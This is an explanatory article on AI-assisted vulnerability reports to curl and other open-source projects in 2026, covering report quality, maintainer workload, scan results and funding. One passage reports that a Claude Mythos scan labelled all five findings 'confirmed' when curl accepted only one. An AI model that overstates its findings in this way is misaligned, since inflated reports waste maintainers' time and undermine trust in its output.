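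The reports changed in March. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and curl was confirming 15–16% of them as vulnerabilities. Many of the rest described real bugs. In an informal poll, people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Django and the Linux kernel, said they had noticed the same trend. Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* adds that maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js backed Stenberg's account.

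Stenberg mainly credits better tools. Ending the rewards probably also helped by removing a reason to send in guesses. The improvement isn't universal. The PHP Foundation was still receiving many invalid reports in the autumn, and the Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* said in September that many AI-generated reports were unhelpful.

Even good reports can be tiring. Stenberg says they now run to hundreds of lines and often repeat themselves. AI models are still bad at telling ordinary bugs from vulnerabilities, though Stenberg adds that people are too. Three AI-assisted reviews of curl in 2026 gave its maintainers a lot to sort out.

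| Review | Issues reported | Vulnerabilities confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos, May | 5 | 1 |
| A Trail of Bits engineer, June | 22 | 1 |
| OSS Scanner, November | 45 | 5 |

Stenberg had been promised direct access to Mythos through Project Glasswing. After weeks of delay, someone else who already had access ran the scan. The report listed all five findings as "confirmed", but curl's security team spent several hours on them and accepted only one, with low severity. Three described behaviour already explained in curl's documentation, and the last was an ordinary bug. An engineer at the security company Trail of Bits did the June review in a week, presumably using OpenAI's models. The number confirmed is from Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, written about a week later, so it may have risen since.

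These numbers make the reviews look less useful than they were. Before OSS Scanner's public launch, Luna Tong of Anthropic used it to find one of the worst curl vulnerabilities in years. If a program used curl to upload data to a malicious server, the server could make curl use memory it had already freed, and possibly run the attacker's code.

Stenberg praised the report, which came with a complete test environment for reproducing the attack. Curl's team received it on 15 September and confirmed the vulnerability within hours. They rated it high severity, although a real attack would have required so many conditions that it would most likely only have crashed the program. When Stenberg wrote about the project's workload earlier in the year, curl hadn't published a high-severity vulnerability since October 2023. The team moved its next release forward by two weeks, to 14 October, and also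 fixed twenty-one less serious vulnerabilities in that version.

### Free scans and unpaid checking

A maintainer can simply reject a false report, but a real one takes more work. Stenberg has to write a patch, find out when the bug appeared, write a public advisory and discuss all of this with the person who reported it. Better reports have therefore increased curl's workload. In the months after March, the project received more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg typically works 50 hours a week on curl, and wrote that his wife had for the first time voiced concern about his hours.

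Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg calls this part of a survival strategy. The drawback is that attackers can also read the reports before users get the fix. OSS Scanner's November findings were all the kind of report that drove curl to adopt this policy.

Maintainers who receive a free scan still have to spend time checking its reports. Based on curl's own figures, if each of the 45 reports took as long to assess as a report did in 2025, checking them took roughly 70 to 540 hours. The real figure is probably towards the lower end, since a report that explains how to reproduce the flaw is faster to check. In return, curl learned of the five vulnerabilities and a larger number of ordinary bugs. That may well be worth the time for software on billions of devices, though most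 of the people who benefit don't do the checking.

Maintainers can't avoid the work by ignoring AI reports, because a real vulnerability is just as dangerous when an AI model finds it, and attackers can use similar models. Refusing to register a minor vulnerability doesn't help much either, because someone else can appeal and have it added to the public list.

Without OSS Scanner, strangers would probably still report many of the same flaws to maintainers, in whatever form they chose. OSS Scanner at least lets a project set the scope and pause the reports. It also follows much of Stenberg's advice on writing a good report, which is to include a patch, even an imperfect one, and a way to reproduce the flaw. But Stenberg also wants a short introduction by a person who understands the problem, which a report can't include if no person has reviewed it.

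The experience of the Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, shows that writing threat models first can make the checking easier. Its staff expected to receive AI reports anyway, so they decided to run the scans themselves. Volunteers from 75 projects first wrote threat models, and the foundation's security team reviewed each one. In August, staff scanned 230 repositories in three days with Claude Mythos 5. Scans with a reviewed threat model cost about a fifth less than scans without one, because Claude spent less effort rediscovering decisions the projects had already documented.

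The foundation reports few false positives but gives no figure, and it has some reason to be generous, since Anthropic donated the scans. Its ranking of the results is still useful. Staff rank findings by how soon maintainers should fix them, given how people use the software, so volunteers don't spend time on a severe flaw in code nobody can reach. Curl doesn't belong to a foundation, so its maintainers have to do this sorting themselves.

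Money could help, depending on what it pays for. TNW (2026) reports that in August Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for a fund to secure open-source software, including by patching vulnerabilities in widely used projects. If the credits pay only for using Claude, they can fund more patches but not more people to review them. Stenberg would prefer the companies that depend on curl to pay for more developers.

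Anthropic recommends OSS Scanner for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. That is sensible, because unchecked reports would add to the backlog of a team that is already behind. But it leaves out many of the projects that need help most, such as a widely used library that one person maintains in their spare time.
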